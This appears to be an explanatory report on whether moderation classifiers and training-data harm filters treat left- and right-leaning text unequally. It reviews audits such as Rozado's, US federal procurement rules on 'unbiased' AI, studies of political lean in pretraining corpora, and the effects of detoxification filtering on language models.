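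People disagree about whether some statements count as hate speech. Many conservatives regard "trans women are men" as a plain statement about sex, while many transgender people hear it as an insult. OpenAI's rule covers the sentence only if the labeller also considers it an insult. The same problem arises with two claims from earlier sections. HateCheck labels it hateful to say that more immigrants in government would ruin the country, and three guardrails flagged the claim that Democrats use asylum to bring in voters. The complaint about definitions is partly right, because some published standards and working classifiers cover claims that people make in ordinary political argument.

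This evidence concerns moderation tools, but these are closely related to corpus filters. Markov and colleagues mention filtering language model training data as one use of such classifiers, and some of their own classifier's training examples came from Common Crawl.

### Rozado's test of unequal protection

The most detailed evidence for the complaint comes from *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The brief tested OpenAI's moderation service as it stood in January 2023. David Rozado combined 356 adjectives for bad traits with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 negative sentences. He then put the name of each of 78 groups into every sentence and compared the groups' average hate scores.

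Disabled people, Black people and gay people ranked near the top, meaning the service was most likely to treat insults against them as hateful. Wealthy people ranked last, just below Republicans. The table gives the ranks of the political groups, where 1 is the most protected.

| Left-wing group | Rank | Right-wing counterpart | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 47 | Right-wingers | 69 |
| Left-wing people | 49 | Right-wing people | 59 |
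| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Leftists | 61 | Rightists | 70 |
| Democrat voters | 67 | Republican voters | 76 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

The left-wing group ranks higher in all six pairs. Rozado concluded that the service allowed negative comments about Republicans more readily than the same comments about Democrats. He got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to the choice of words.

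The four party labels accounted for 2.4% of the variation in scores, less than the eight ideological labels (6.6%) or whether a sentence named women or men (7.8%). Most of the remaining variation must come from the adjectives and templates. Rozado's charts show average scores rather than the number of sentences flagged, so readers can't tell from them how many more insults about Republicans got through.

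A group's rank also depended heavily on the name used for it. "Blacks" ranked 2nd and "African Americans" 19th. "Right-wing people" ranked slightly above "leftists". "Non-disabled" people ranked 23rd, above white people, Christians and men, probably because the classifier reacted to the word "disabled". Much of the ranking may therefore reflect which words appeared in the hateful text the classifier was trained on, rather than any judgement about who deserves protection.

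Rozado's explanation is that the service mostly favoured groups the left considers disadvantaged. He lists exceptions, including the old, the poor and people with little education, who got little protection. White people also ranked one place above Native Americans, and Christians ranked well above atheists. Rozado acknowledges that the party gap is the hardest result to explain this way, because few people regard Democrats as disadvantaged.

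### How OpenAI balanced its classifier

OpenAI had already reported bias in its classifier and tried to reduce it. Earlier versions rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues responded by adding training examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled the sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as a "black blanket". This was meant to teach the classifier that neither a negative adjective nor the name of a group is hateful alone, but that the combination can be.

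Adding 69,000 of these constructed examples raised the average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 means the classifier ranks every hateful text above every harmless one. Markov and colleagues report that some bias remained, since the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score and "her" its sexual score. They also acknowledge that most of their data came from an American context.

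This method compares groups with objects, so it can't make the classifier treat groups alike. A classifier could learn that "Latinos are selfish" is hateful and that a sentence about a selfish blanket is harmless, and still score insults about Democrats as more hateful than insults about Republicans. To correct that gap, OpenAI would have needed matched sentences about both parties, labeled the same way.

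The paper appeared before Rozado's test and doesn't explain the party gap. The gap may have the same kind of cause that Jigsaw's researchers found for the high scores for "gay". If "Democrats" appeared in hateful training examples more often than "Republicans", the score for "Democrats" would rise without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Outsiders can't check this because the training data include private text from OpenAI's customers.

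### Insults against a group and speech by its members

Rozado measured how well the service protected groups from insults, not whether it removed what those groups wrote. A service could miss every insult about Republicans without removing anything Republicans post, so weak protection from insults doesn't prove that it suppresses conservative speech.

The audit of wrong flags by Proebsting and colleagues is a more direct measure of suppression. The reason for a wrong flag also depended on the group the text mentioned. Systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or for health-related reasons, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Mentioning Christians made little difference. However, harmless text about Christians isn't the same as text by conservatives, and the audit did not include political parties among its groups.

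A filter that removes insults about one party more often than insults about the other can change both which insults remain in a web corpus and how much writing each party loses. Suppose each party's supporters have written 100,000 documents, 1,000 of which insult the other party, and a filter deletes 600 of the insults about Democrats and 400 of those about Republicans. Republicans lose more of their own writing, but their share of all the documents falls only from 50% to about 49.95%. The balance of insults changes much more, from equal numbers to 600 attacks on Republicans for every 400 on Democrats.

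A filter with the bias Rozado found could therefore leave the amount of conservative text almost unchanged while making the remaining text more hostile to conservatives. These numbers are only illustrative, since Rozado did not run the service on a corpus.

### Results from newer systems

OpenAI has since replaced the classifier that Rozado tested, and Fasching and Lelkes included its successor in their comparison of seven systems. Seventeen of their 125 groups were ideological, but when they discuss results for individual groups, they don't compare Democrats with Republicans. Their comparison of attacks on Christians and on "woke people", described earlier, doesn't test the party gap.

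Fasching and Lelkes also asked the general chatbots whether each sentence was hateful, yes or no. A chatbot can give attacks on two groups the same score but call only one of them hateful. Mistral Large began calling attacks on Christians and on "woke people" hateful at a score of about 0.4, but attacks on Asian people only at about 0.5. Its cutoffs for Christians and "woke people" showed no sign of a left-right difference.

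Their friendly sentences come closer to testing whether a system would remove a political group's own speech. Mistral's moderation service gave praise for "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave it zero. Praise for "commies" averaged below 0.035 across the systems, so Mistral's service can't have scored it much above 0.25. A developer who filtered a corpus with that service would probably delete friendly text about the alt-right and keep friendly text about communists. Since the alt-right overlaps with white nationalism, the result is weak evidence of how the service treats mainstream conservatives.

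*Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared how moderation services treat identity groups, such as those based on race and sexuality, and found OpenAI's service the least biased. Civelli and colleagues compared attacks on the two parties, but they used models they had given left-wing or right-wing personas. None of these studies repeats Rozado's party test on an ordinary moderation service, so his result is still good evidence about one classifier in January 2023 but weak evidence about those in use now.

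### Hall's book and the Media Research Center

In 2026 the complaint shifted from moderation services to chatbots' answers. Wynton Hall, author of *Code Red*, a book about the politics of AI, asked Google's Gemini to identify US senators whose statements violated Google's hate speech policies. According to Fox News, which reviewed a recording of the test, Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. It cited Marsha Blackburn for calling transgender identity a harmful cultural influence, and Tom Cotton for co-sponsoring a bill to keep transgender students out of sports.

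The Cotton example most clearly supports the claim about definitions, because a bill on school sports is ordinary legislative work. But Gemini's answer was only an interpretation of Google's policy. Google had not removed anything the senators wrote, and one chatbot answer doesn't show how a Google classifier would score their speeches. Google replied that Gemini's answers aren't always perfect and that surveys rank it among the least biased models.

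Hall also argues that developers train models on huge amounts of text from the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic* and Reuters while largely excluding conservative outlets. He suggests a political motive, saying that 85% of political donations from employees of Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google go to Democrats. The donations point to a possible motive, but they don't show that developers excluded any outlet.

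A conservative outlet could be missing from a corpus because a harm filter deleted its pages, a quality filter scored them low, its owner blocked the crawler, or a developer bought a licence from a rival instead. Only the first reason would support a complaint about harm filters. Hall wants companies to disclose their training data, which would at least let outsiders check whether such outlets are included.

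The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, has gathered examples of chatbots relying on left-leaning sources. Fox News described a similar test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were asked for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. All three gave little or no detail of offensive posts that Fox had just reported. Chatbots look up recent news to answer such questions, so their choice of sources is evidence about search, not pretraining. The test was also very small, with one question about one candidate.

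In another of the group's examples, ChatGPT responded in January 2026 that nobody had assassinated the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A model whose training data ended before his death in September 2025 could make that mistake without any political bias. The only example in the Fox report directly about training data is a 2024 agreement that lets OpenAI use the *Atlantic*'s archive. Adding a liberal magazine could shift a corpus to the left even if no harm filter removed a conservative page.

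Conservative sources don't necessarily make a chatbot's answers conservative either. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet scored on the left in both quizzes. Gab's chatbot Arya, which its makers had deliberately trained to be conservative, scored far to the right. Similarly, in 2023 Rozado moved an OpenAI model to the right with a few hundred examples for less than $300. Deliberate training after pretraining can evidently change a chatbot's politics a great deal, so its answers are a poor guide to what a filter removed from its corpus.

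A complaint from March 2026 was that ChatGPT warned that links to the Republican fundraising site WinRed might be unsafe but gave no such warning for its Democratic equivalent, ActBlue. OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) records OpenAI's explanation that this was a technical glitch. The difference in treatment was real, but it came from a safety check on links, not from a text filter or ChatGPT's answers to political questions.

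### What the US government requires

The complaint became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally put partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

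Both principles concern what a model produces. The order sets no rules for training data or web-corpus filters, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A harm filter would seem to breach the order only if a developer used the filter intentionally to put partisan judgements into the model's answers. An unplanned side effect like those found in C4 would probably not breach the order.

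On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires agencies to ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased outputs, and a "card" describing the model, system or data. A data card might describe how a developer filtered the corpus, but OMB notes that sellers rarely supply all three kinds of card. A seller could therefore provide a model card and disclose very little about its data.

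Agencies may ask for more information if their planned use calls for it. OMB's list of further questions includes one about pretraining steps that affect the factual accuracy of outputs and one about the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict. An agency could use the first to ask about a corpus filter, but the second covers only what the finished model may produce. OMB neither bans nor requires filters on training data. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

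The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted its own contract terms in 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), named DEI as a dogma that models must not favour, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) noted. That draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the two principles. The June draft was stricter and required them to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

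GSA then dropped most of this language. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately. The word "train" covers an earlier stage of development than the order's wording does, but the duty still concerns how the model answers. GSA also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

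The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reported its new instructions on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* explains that officials may ask contractors about training and content moderation, depending on how they will use the model. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles. As in OMB's guidance, officials may ask how a developer trained a model, but a breach depends on the model's output.

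These rules may do little to expose side effects. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB's guidance does not require sellers to compare a corpus before and after filtering, and a seller that has never done so would have no side effects to report. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

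## Measuring political lean in moderation and training data

Rozado tested invented insults and Hall asked a chatbot a single question, so neither measured how much text each political side loses to moderation. Researchers have mostly measured that loss on social media, where they can see who posted what and whether the platform acted.

### Suspended users and misleading posts

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tracked 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election, half with the hashtag #Trump2020 and half with #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

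The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the other group, based on eight fact-checkers' ratings of 60 news sites for the study. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected its readers to object that "misinformation" is a contested label. Ratings from politically balanced panels of ordinary people led to the same result, which partly answers that objection. According to MIT Sloan, ratings from Republicans alone did too.

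The study compared groups, so it can't explain why Twitter suspended any particular account. The study period includes the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and some suspensions may have had more to do with the attack than with links to news sites. Mosleh (2024), in a summary titled *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, accepts that the results don't rule out bias at Twitter. The users were also unusually political and don't represent Americans in general.

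Community Notes, the system that replaced professional fact-checking on X (formerly Twitter), allows a different test. Any participating user can propose a note saying a post is misleading. The note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024.

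Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and the notes on Republicans' posts passed more often (10.4% compared with 6.8%). As a result, 13,658 notes passed on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3. Notes need agreement across political lines to pass, so if hostile Democrats had caused the first gap by proposing unfair notes, this requirement should have narrowed it, but the gap grew.

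Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans. But that sample covered posts on every subject, and Republicans may write a larger share of the political posts that attract notes. The difference in how often notes passed is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how much each side posts.

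Neither study provides much evidence about harm filters, because word lists and toxicity classifiers don't check whether a statement is true. The two kinds of moderation may still overlap somewhat. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* cites earlier research in which accounts suspended around the 2020 election used more curse words and shared more right-leaning news than other accounts.

### Which side's posts score as toxic

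In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured toxicity by running OpenAI's moderation service on 726,566 posts on X from the five weeks around election day in 2024. A language model labelled each post left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral from its text. The service flagged 21.4% of right-leaning posts, 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones.

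The gap between right and left is much larger in the raw counts than in these rates. The service flagged about 77,000 posts from the right and 23,000 from the left. Most of that threefold difference exists because the right posted more, with right-leaning posts making up 49.7% of the collection and left-leaning posts only 17.1%. Deleting every flagged post would reduce the right's share of all partisan posts only from 74.4% to 73.8%.

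The gap was much larger on some issues. The last column of this table shows what would happen if each side started with half the partisan posts on an issue and a filter deleted posts at the rates shown.

| Issue | Left-leaning posts flagged | Right-leaning posts flagged | Right's share after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% | 39.6% |
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% | 43.7% |
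| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| Race and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| Climate change | 4.9% | 12.1% | 48.0% |
| Democracy | 12.8% | 15.3% | 49.3% |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% | 50.2% |

A filter with these rates would noticeably change the corpus's coverage of debates about immigration and abortion but barely affect its coverage of the debate about the economy. The conservative complaint is therefore more plausible for a few subjects than for conservative text as a whole.

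The rates for violent crime need particular care because OpenAI's service flags violent content as well as harassment and hate. Cao and colleagues suspect that it often flags text for describing crimes and wars rather than for hostility. A post that reports a murder to argue for longer prison sentences could then count as toxic because of its subject, much as a page of medical advice fails the C4 word list.

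Using OpenAI's scores is also circular. Rozado found that an earlier version rated insults against Democrats as more hateful than the same insults against Republicans. If the newer version does the same, right-leaning posts will have a higher measured rate even when both sides are equally rude.

Perspective provides a partial check. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, used it to score 261,501 original posts from the same public collection of election posts. The median score was 0.144 for posts that favoured Republicans and 0.129 for posts that favoured Democrats. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. In a random pair with one post from each side, the pro-Republican post would have the higher score about 50.7% of the time.

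The pattern differed in replies, where Democrats replying to Republicans had a median score of 0.263, slightly above the 0.237 for Republicans replying to Democrats. Both groups scored lower when replying to their own supporters. A filter could therefore remove a different mix of text from a corpus of comment threads than from a corpus of original posts. But Republicans wrote 3.7 times as many replies to the other side as Democrats did, so a filter might still remove more Republican replies in total.

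All these medians are far below the thresholds developers use. Singh and colleagues compared the full ranges of scores rather than the share of posts above 0.5 or 0.8, so their results don't show how many posts from each side a filter would delete.

### How far deleting toxic tweets shifts a debate

The number of deleted posts doesn't measure how much the deletions change a debate. Deleting the only 3% of tweets that make a particular argument would change a debate far more than deleting 3% at random. The March 2026 version of *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, by Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, measures this kind of change in 5 million US political tweets.

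The researchers used a language model called BERTweet to turn each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Each tweet can then be treated as a point in 768-dimensional space, where tweets with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers calculated the centre of these points, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the points vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. They then deleted the tweets that Perspective scored above a threshold and recalculated both.

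The Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, combines the changes in centre and spread:

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂) ]

The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after deletion, and Σ without a subscript is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The determinant, det, summarises a cloud's spread in one number. The first part of the formula grows as the centre moves, and the second grows as the spread changes. If nothing changes, D is 0. In one dimension, moving the centre by one standard deviation gives a D of 0.125, and halving the variance gives about 0.03. The formula assumes that the points follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

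At a threshold of 0.8, the filter deleted 3% of the tweets and produced a distance of about 0.07. To give this number some meaning, the researchers compared it with other deletions:

- Deleting the same number of tweets at random produced almost no distance.
- Sorting the tweets into 67 topics and deleting 4 topics at random produced about the same distance, but this removed 6% of the tweets.
- Deleting the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud, which comes close to the largest possible effect, produced about five times the distance.

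About 96% of the increase in distance came from a narrower spread, which the researchers interpret as a loss of views that people rarely express.

At least some of the effect must come from what the tweets were about, not just from the loss of swear words. Tweets full of swear words probably sit in their own part of the cloud, so the researchers tested whether this explained the result by removing the directions associated with toxicity from the embeddings. The distance shrank but remained substantial. Replacing toxic tweets with polite rewordings also shifted the debate less than deleting them did.

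Insults to politicians were the most affected topic, followed by racism and Trump. Black Lives Matter and the police were also among the twenty most affected. Even in these topics, the filter kept about nine in ten tweets. The shift was comparable in size to deleting four topics, but no topic disappeared.

None of this shows whether the debate moved left or right, because the distance has no political direction. Deleting insults against Trump could produce the same distance as deleting insults by his supporters. The topic counts don't show direction either, since a tweet about racism may come from a victim or a racist. The researchers point out that a filter could remove one side of every topic without changing the mix of topics.

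The sample probably also understates what a filter would do to unmoderated text. Twitter had already deleted some tweets, and the sample includes only accounts that were still active at the start of 2022, so it is missing users whom Twitter permanently suspended after the 2020 election. But the result doesn't depend on Perspective alone. Detoxify, which is closer to the classifiers developers use on web corpora, gave similar distances.

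### Left and right in training data

Researchers have to judge a web page's political lean from its text, because web pages don't have hashtags or follower lists. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for the training data of three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised). They drew random samples from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label every sampled document left, right or neutral. The neutral label covers both balanced political text and nonpolitical text.

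| Data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
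| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but the two together never exceed 6.3% of the sample. The post-training data, which is used after pretraining to train a model to answer users, leans furthest left. It consists of dialogue rather than crawled web pages, so a filter on a web corpus can't have caused its lean. Common keywords in its political documents include "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respect", which suggests that some of the documents labelled left-leaning are chatbot answers that decline to repeat a prejudice.

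The classifier missed left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of political documents from Dolma, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated how much left-leaning text there is.

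Neutral documents are a bigger source of uncertainty. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since it labelled only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3 as political. But nearly all web text is neutral, so if the classifier mislabelled just 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3, those mistakes would make up about a third of the documents it labelled political. The set of web documents used to check the classifier contained no neutral ones, so its real error rate on neutral web pages is unknown.

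As a second check, the researchers counted pages from 94 news outlets whose lean they knew from human ratings. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matched pages in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. This is weak confirmation because the shares mostly reflect the makeup of the list of popular American news sites, where 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of pages, the left's share would have been 79%.

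The lean also varies widely by issue, which a single left-right ratio hides. The researchers used another model to decide whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported what they call a liberal society, which includes civil rights, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, and 641 opposed it. On restricting migration, the sample was almost evenly split, with 234 documents in favour and 280 against.

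*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in C4. The study had language models judge text on 15 political topics while answering as people with different political views. The text leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. In RefinedWeb, documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by nearly three to one. The studies chose different topics and methods, so the disagreement on economics may not reflect a real difference between the corpora.

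The C4 word list removed pages mentioning sexual orientation at an unusually high rate, yet the remaining text still leaned left on LGBTQ rights. The list may have removed text from both sides about equally, or the original pages may have leaned even further left. The study examined only the finished corpus, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Whether curation changes the lean

Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and other curation have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political direction. Their main evidence is that the four pretraining datasets lean the same way on all eight policies, and that the strength of those leanings has an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets.

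That correlation can be high even if filters change the lean considerably. It measures whether two corpora have the same pattern across issues, so one corpus could lean further left than another on every issue and still correlate perfectly with it. The ratios in the table differ noticeably, from 1.66 to 2.55. For Olmo 2, the previous generation of the same model, the ratios were about 2.8 in the main stage's data and 3.1 in the later stage's. If the researchers labelled both generations in the same way, the developer's choices of sources and filters reduced the lean by more than a third.

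The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron's team describes as the least curated of the four corpora, lean further left than the two Olmo 3 datasets. If harm filters were deleting conservative text on a large scale, the more curated datasets should lean further left. This is only weak evidence against the idea that filtering is what makes corpora lean left, because the corpora draw on different sources, and curation includes quality filters and topic weights as well as harm filters.

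Critics care about the political content of training data mainly because models may absorb it. Across the eight policies, the positions in the data correlated with those the models expressed at 0.88 on average. This can't show that one caused the other, because the comparison covered only eight policies and didn't test the effect of changing the data.

### Which news sites are in C4

C4 can be used to test Hall's claim that developers largely exclude conservative outlets. In April 2023, The Washington Post published an analysis that ranked the websites in the corpus by how much text each supplied. Willison (2023), a software developer, used the Post's search tool to look up his own blog, which ranked 106,649th with 189,767 tokens.

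Half of the ten largest sites were news outlets: the *New York Times* (4th), the *Los Angeles Times* (6th), the *Guardian* (7th), *Forbes* (8th) and *HuffPost* (9th). The *Post* itself ranked 11th. The Russian state outlet RT ranked 65th, the right-wing site Breitbart 159th, and VDARE, an anti-immigration site with links to white supremacy, 993rd.

These ranks partly support Hall's complaint, because several liberal newspapers supply more text than Breitbart. But they also show that C4's filters did not exclude Breitbart or even VDARE. In a corpus with this many sites, any site in the top thousand supplies far more text than a typical one.

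The *Post*'s ranking covers only the pages that remained after the blocklist was applied. The C4 team didn't select outlets by name, and a newspaper may rank high simply because it has published more articles or because the crawler visited it more often. Finding out whether the blocklist removed a larger share of Breitbart's pages than of the *New York Times*'s would require comparing each site's pages before and after filtering.

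### Why a left-leaning corpus doesn't implicate a filter

The same problem affects every measurement of a finished corpus. Let L and R be the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents before filtering, and let g_L and g_R be the filter's removal rates for each. The ratio after filtering is:

(L / R) × (1 − g_L) / (1 − g_R)

A study of the finished corpus can't separate the filter's effect from the political lean of the raw text. RefinedWeb's left-to-right ratio of 2.27 could come from raw text with the same ratio and a filter that deleted equal shares of both sides' documents. It could also come from balanced raw text and a filter that deleted 56% of the right's documents and none of the left's. Or the raw ratio could have been 3, and a filter biased against the left could have deleted 24% of the left's documents and none of the right's, leaving a corpus that still leaned left.

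By the same formula, a filter that turned balanced text into Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 by itself would have to remove 44% of right-leaning documents and no left-leaning ones. Removal rates that high are rare in the evidence so far. The C4 list removed 42% of documents labelled African American English, but only 7.6% of documents overall.

The flag rates from the 2024 election posts imply a much smaller effect. A filter that deleted 18.9% of left-leaning documents and 21.4% of right-leaning ones would multiply the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents by 1.03, raising it from 1.72 to 1.77. Web pages may differ from election posts, and on immigration alone the ratio would rise by 29%. Still, harm filters probably explain only a small part of the overall lean. The rest could come from who writes on the web, what the crawler collects, which sources developers choose and how their quality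 filters work.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the C4 list disproportionately removed left-leaning text. Ceron's team found that in several datasets the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities were common subjects of left-leaning documents but not of right-leaning ones. Among the identities Dodge's team tested, the C4 list removed text on sexual orientation at the highest rates. But much of that text was pornography, and sermons against homosexuality use many of the same words as articles in favour of gay rights.

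### The missing comparison

The direct way to settle this is to measure g_L and g_R for one harm filter on one web corpus, but no one appears to have published such an audit. Dodge's team had the removed text but didn't sort it by political position. Ceron's and You's teams did sort text this way, but they didn't examine what filters had removed.

For C4, the materials already exist, because Dodge's team put the version without the word list online. A researcher could sample the removed documents and the full unfiltered version, label both samples by political lean, and calculate the removal rate for right-leaning text as:

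g_R = r × P(right given removed) / P(right)

Here r is the overall removal rate, 7.6%. If right-leaning text made up 2% of the removed documents and 1.5% of the unfiltered corpus, the list would have removed about 10% of the right-leaning text. The same calculation for left-leaning text would give g_L, and comparing the two rates would show which way the list shifted the corpus.

If 2% of removed documents are right-leaning, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 2,000 of them, enough to estimate their share to within about 4% of its value. Ceron's team needed roughly 24 hours on one GPU to label 100,000 documents, so labelling two samples of that size would take only about two days.

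Getting reliable labels would be harder. A language model may assign text to a political side because of an angry tone or a swear word, and the removed documents contain more of both. If it labeled ordinary profanity as right-wing, the results would show a political bias that the filter doesn't have. Human readers from both parties would need to check samples of the removed and the surviving text separately, including documents that the model labeled neutral.

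The researcher should also break down the results by issue, since a gap on immigration could disappear in an average dominated by other subjects. Because the C4 list removes long pages more often, they should compare pages of similar length and count lost tokens as well as lost documents. Running a toxicity classifier on the same unfiltered text at several thresholds would show whether any gap was specific to the word list.

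One side may have written more of the abuse the filter was meant to remove, so a gap in removal rates would not show that the filter made more mistakes about that side. To test for that, a researcher would need to have readers judge which deleted pages were harmful, without telling them that the filter had deleted the pages, and then compare false positives for each side. The studies of labellers suggest that liberal and conservative readers would disagree about some pages, so the researcher should report each group's verdicts separately.

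## What filtering does to models, and alternatives to deletion

Removal rates describe a corpus, not the model that a developer trains on it. To find out what a harm filter does to a model, researchers train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare the two. Many of them measure how well each model predicts a given text. If a model gives the first token of a text the probability p₁, the second p₂ and so on, its loss on a text of n tokens is:

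loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises the perplexity by about 10%.

### Predicting text by and about minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment on this subject in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and reduced its toxicity after pretraining instead of filtering a corpus. They tried four methods. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words away from toxic text, and one generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic. All four relied on a public set of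 comments labelled for toxicity.

The team then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One steering method multiplied it by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". The team also compared the White-aligned tweets with versions of them in African American English (AAE). Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. Under the strongest setting of the other steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. That 400-fold difference is a poor guide to practice, because the method's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite.

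In a more informative test, crowdworkers compared the altered models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with GPT-2's own. The altered models did worse on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones in fluency, style and especially staying on topic. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, in which AAE and identity words appear too often in text marked toxic. A model that learns to avoid such text also learns to avoid the dialect and those identity words.

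In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They made the filtered versions by deleting every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

Filtering made the models less toxic. The researchers had each model continue each harmless prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. That share fell from 44% for the model trained on all of C4 to 17% for the one trained under the strictest filter. But the strictest filter also raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents in C4 (about 1.2 times the perplexity) and by 0.9 on the most toxic (about 2.5 times).

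Filtering hurt performance more for some groups than for others. The model trained on all of C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more for tweets in AAE than for White-aligned tweets, widening the existing gap between them (5.53 for AAE and 4.77 for White-aligned tweets before filtering).

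The strictest of these filters deleted almost four in five documents, far more than any harm filter described so far. Welbl and colleagues report no model trained on an equally small random sample of C4. Losing text of any kind might hurt a rare dialect most, so part of the gap could come from the smaller corpus rather than the classifier's bias.

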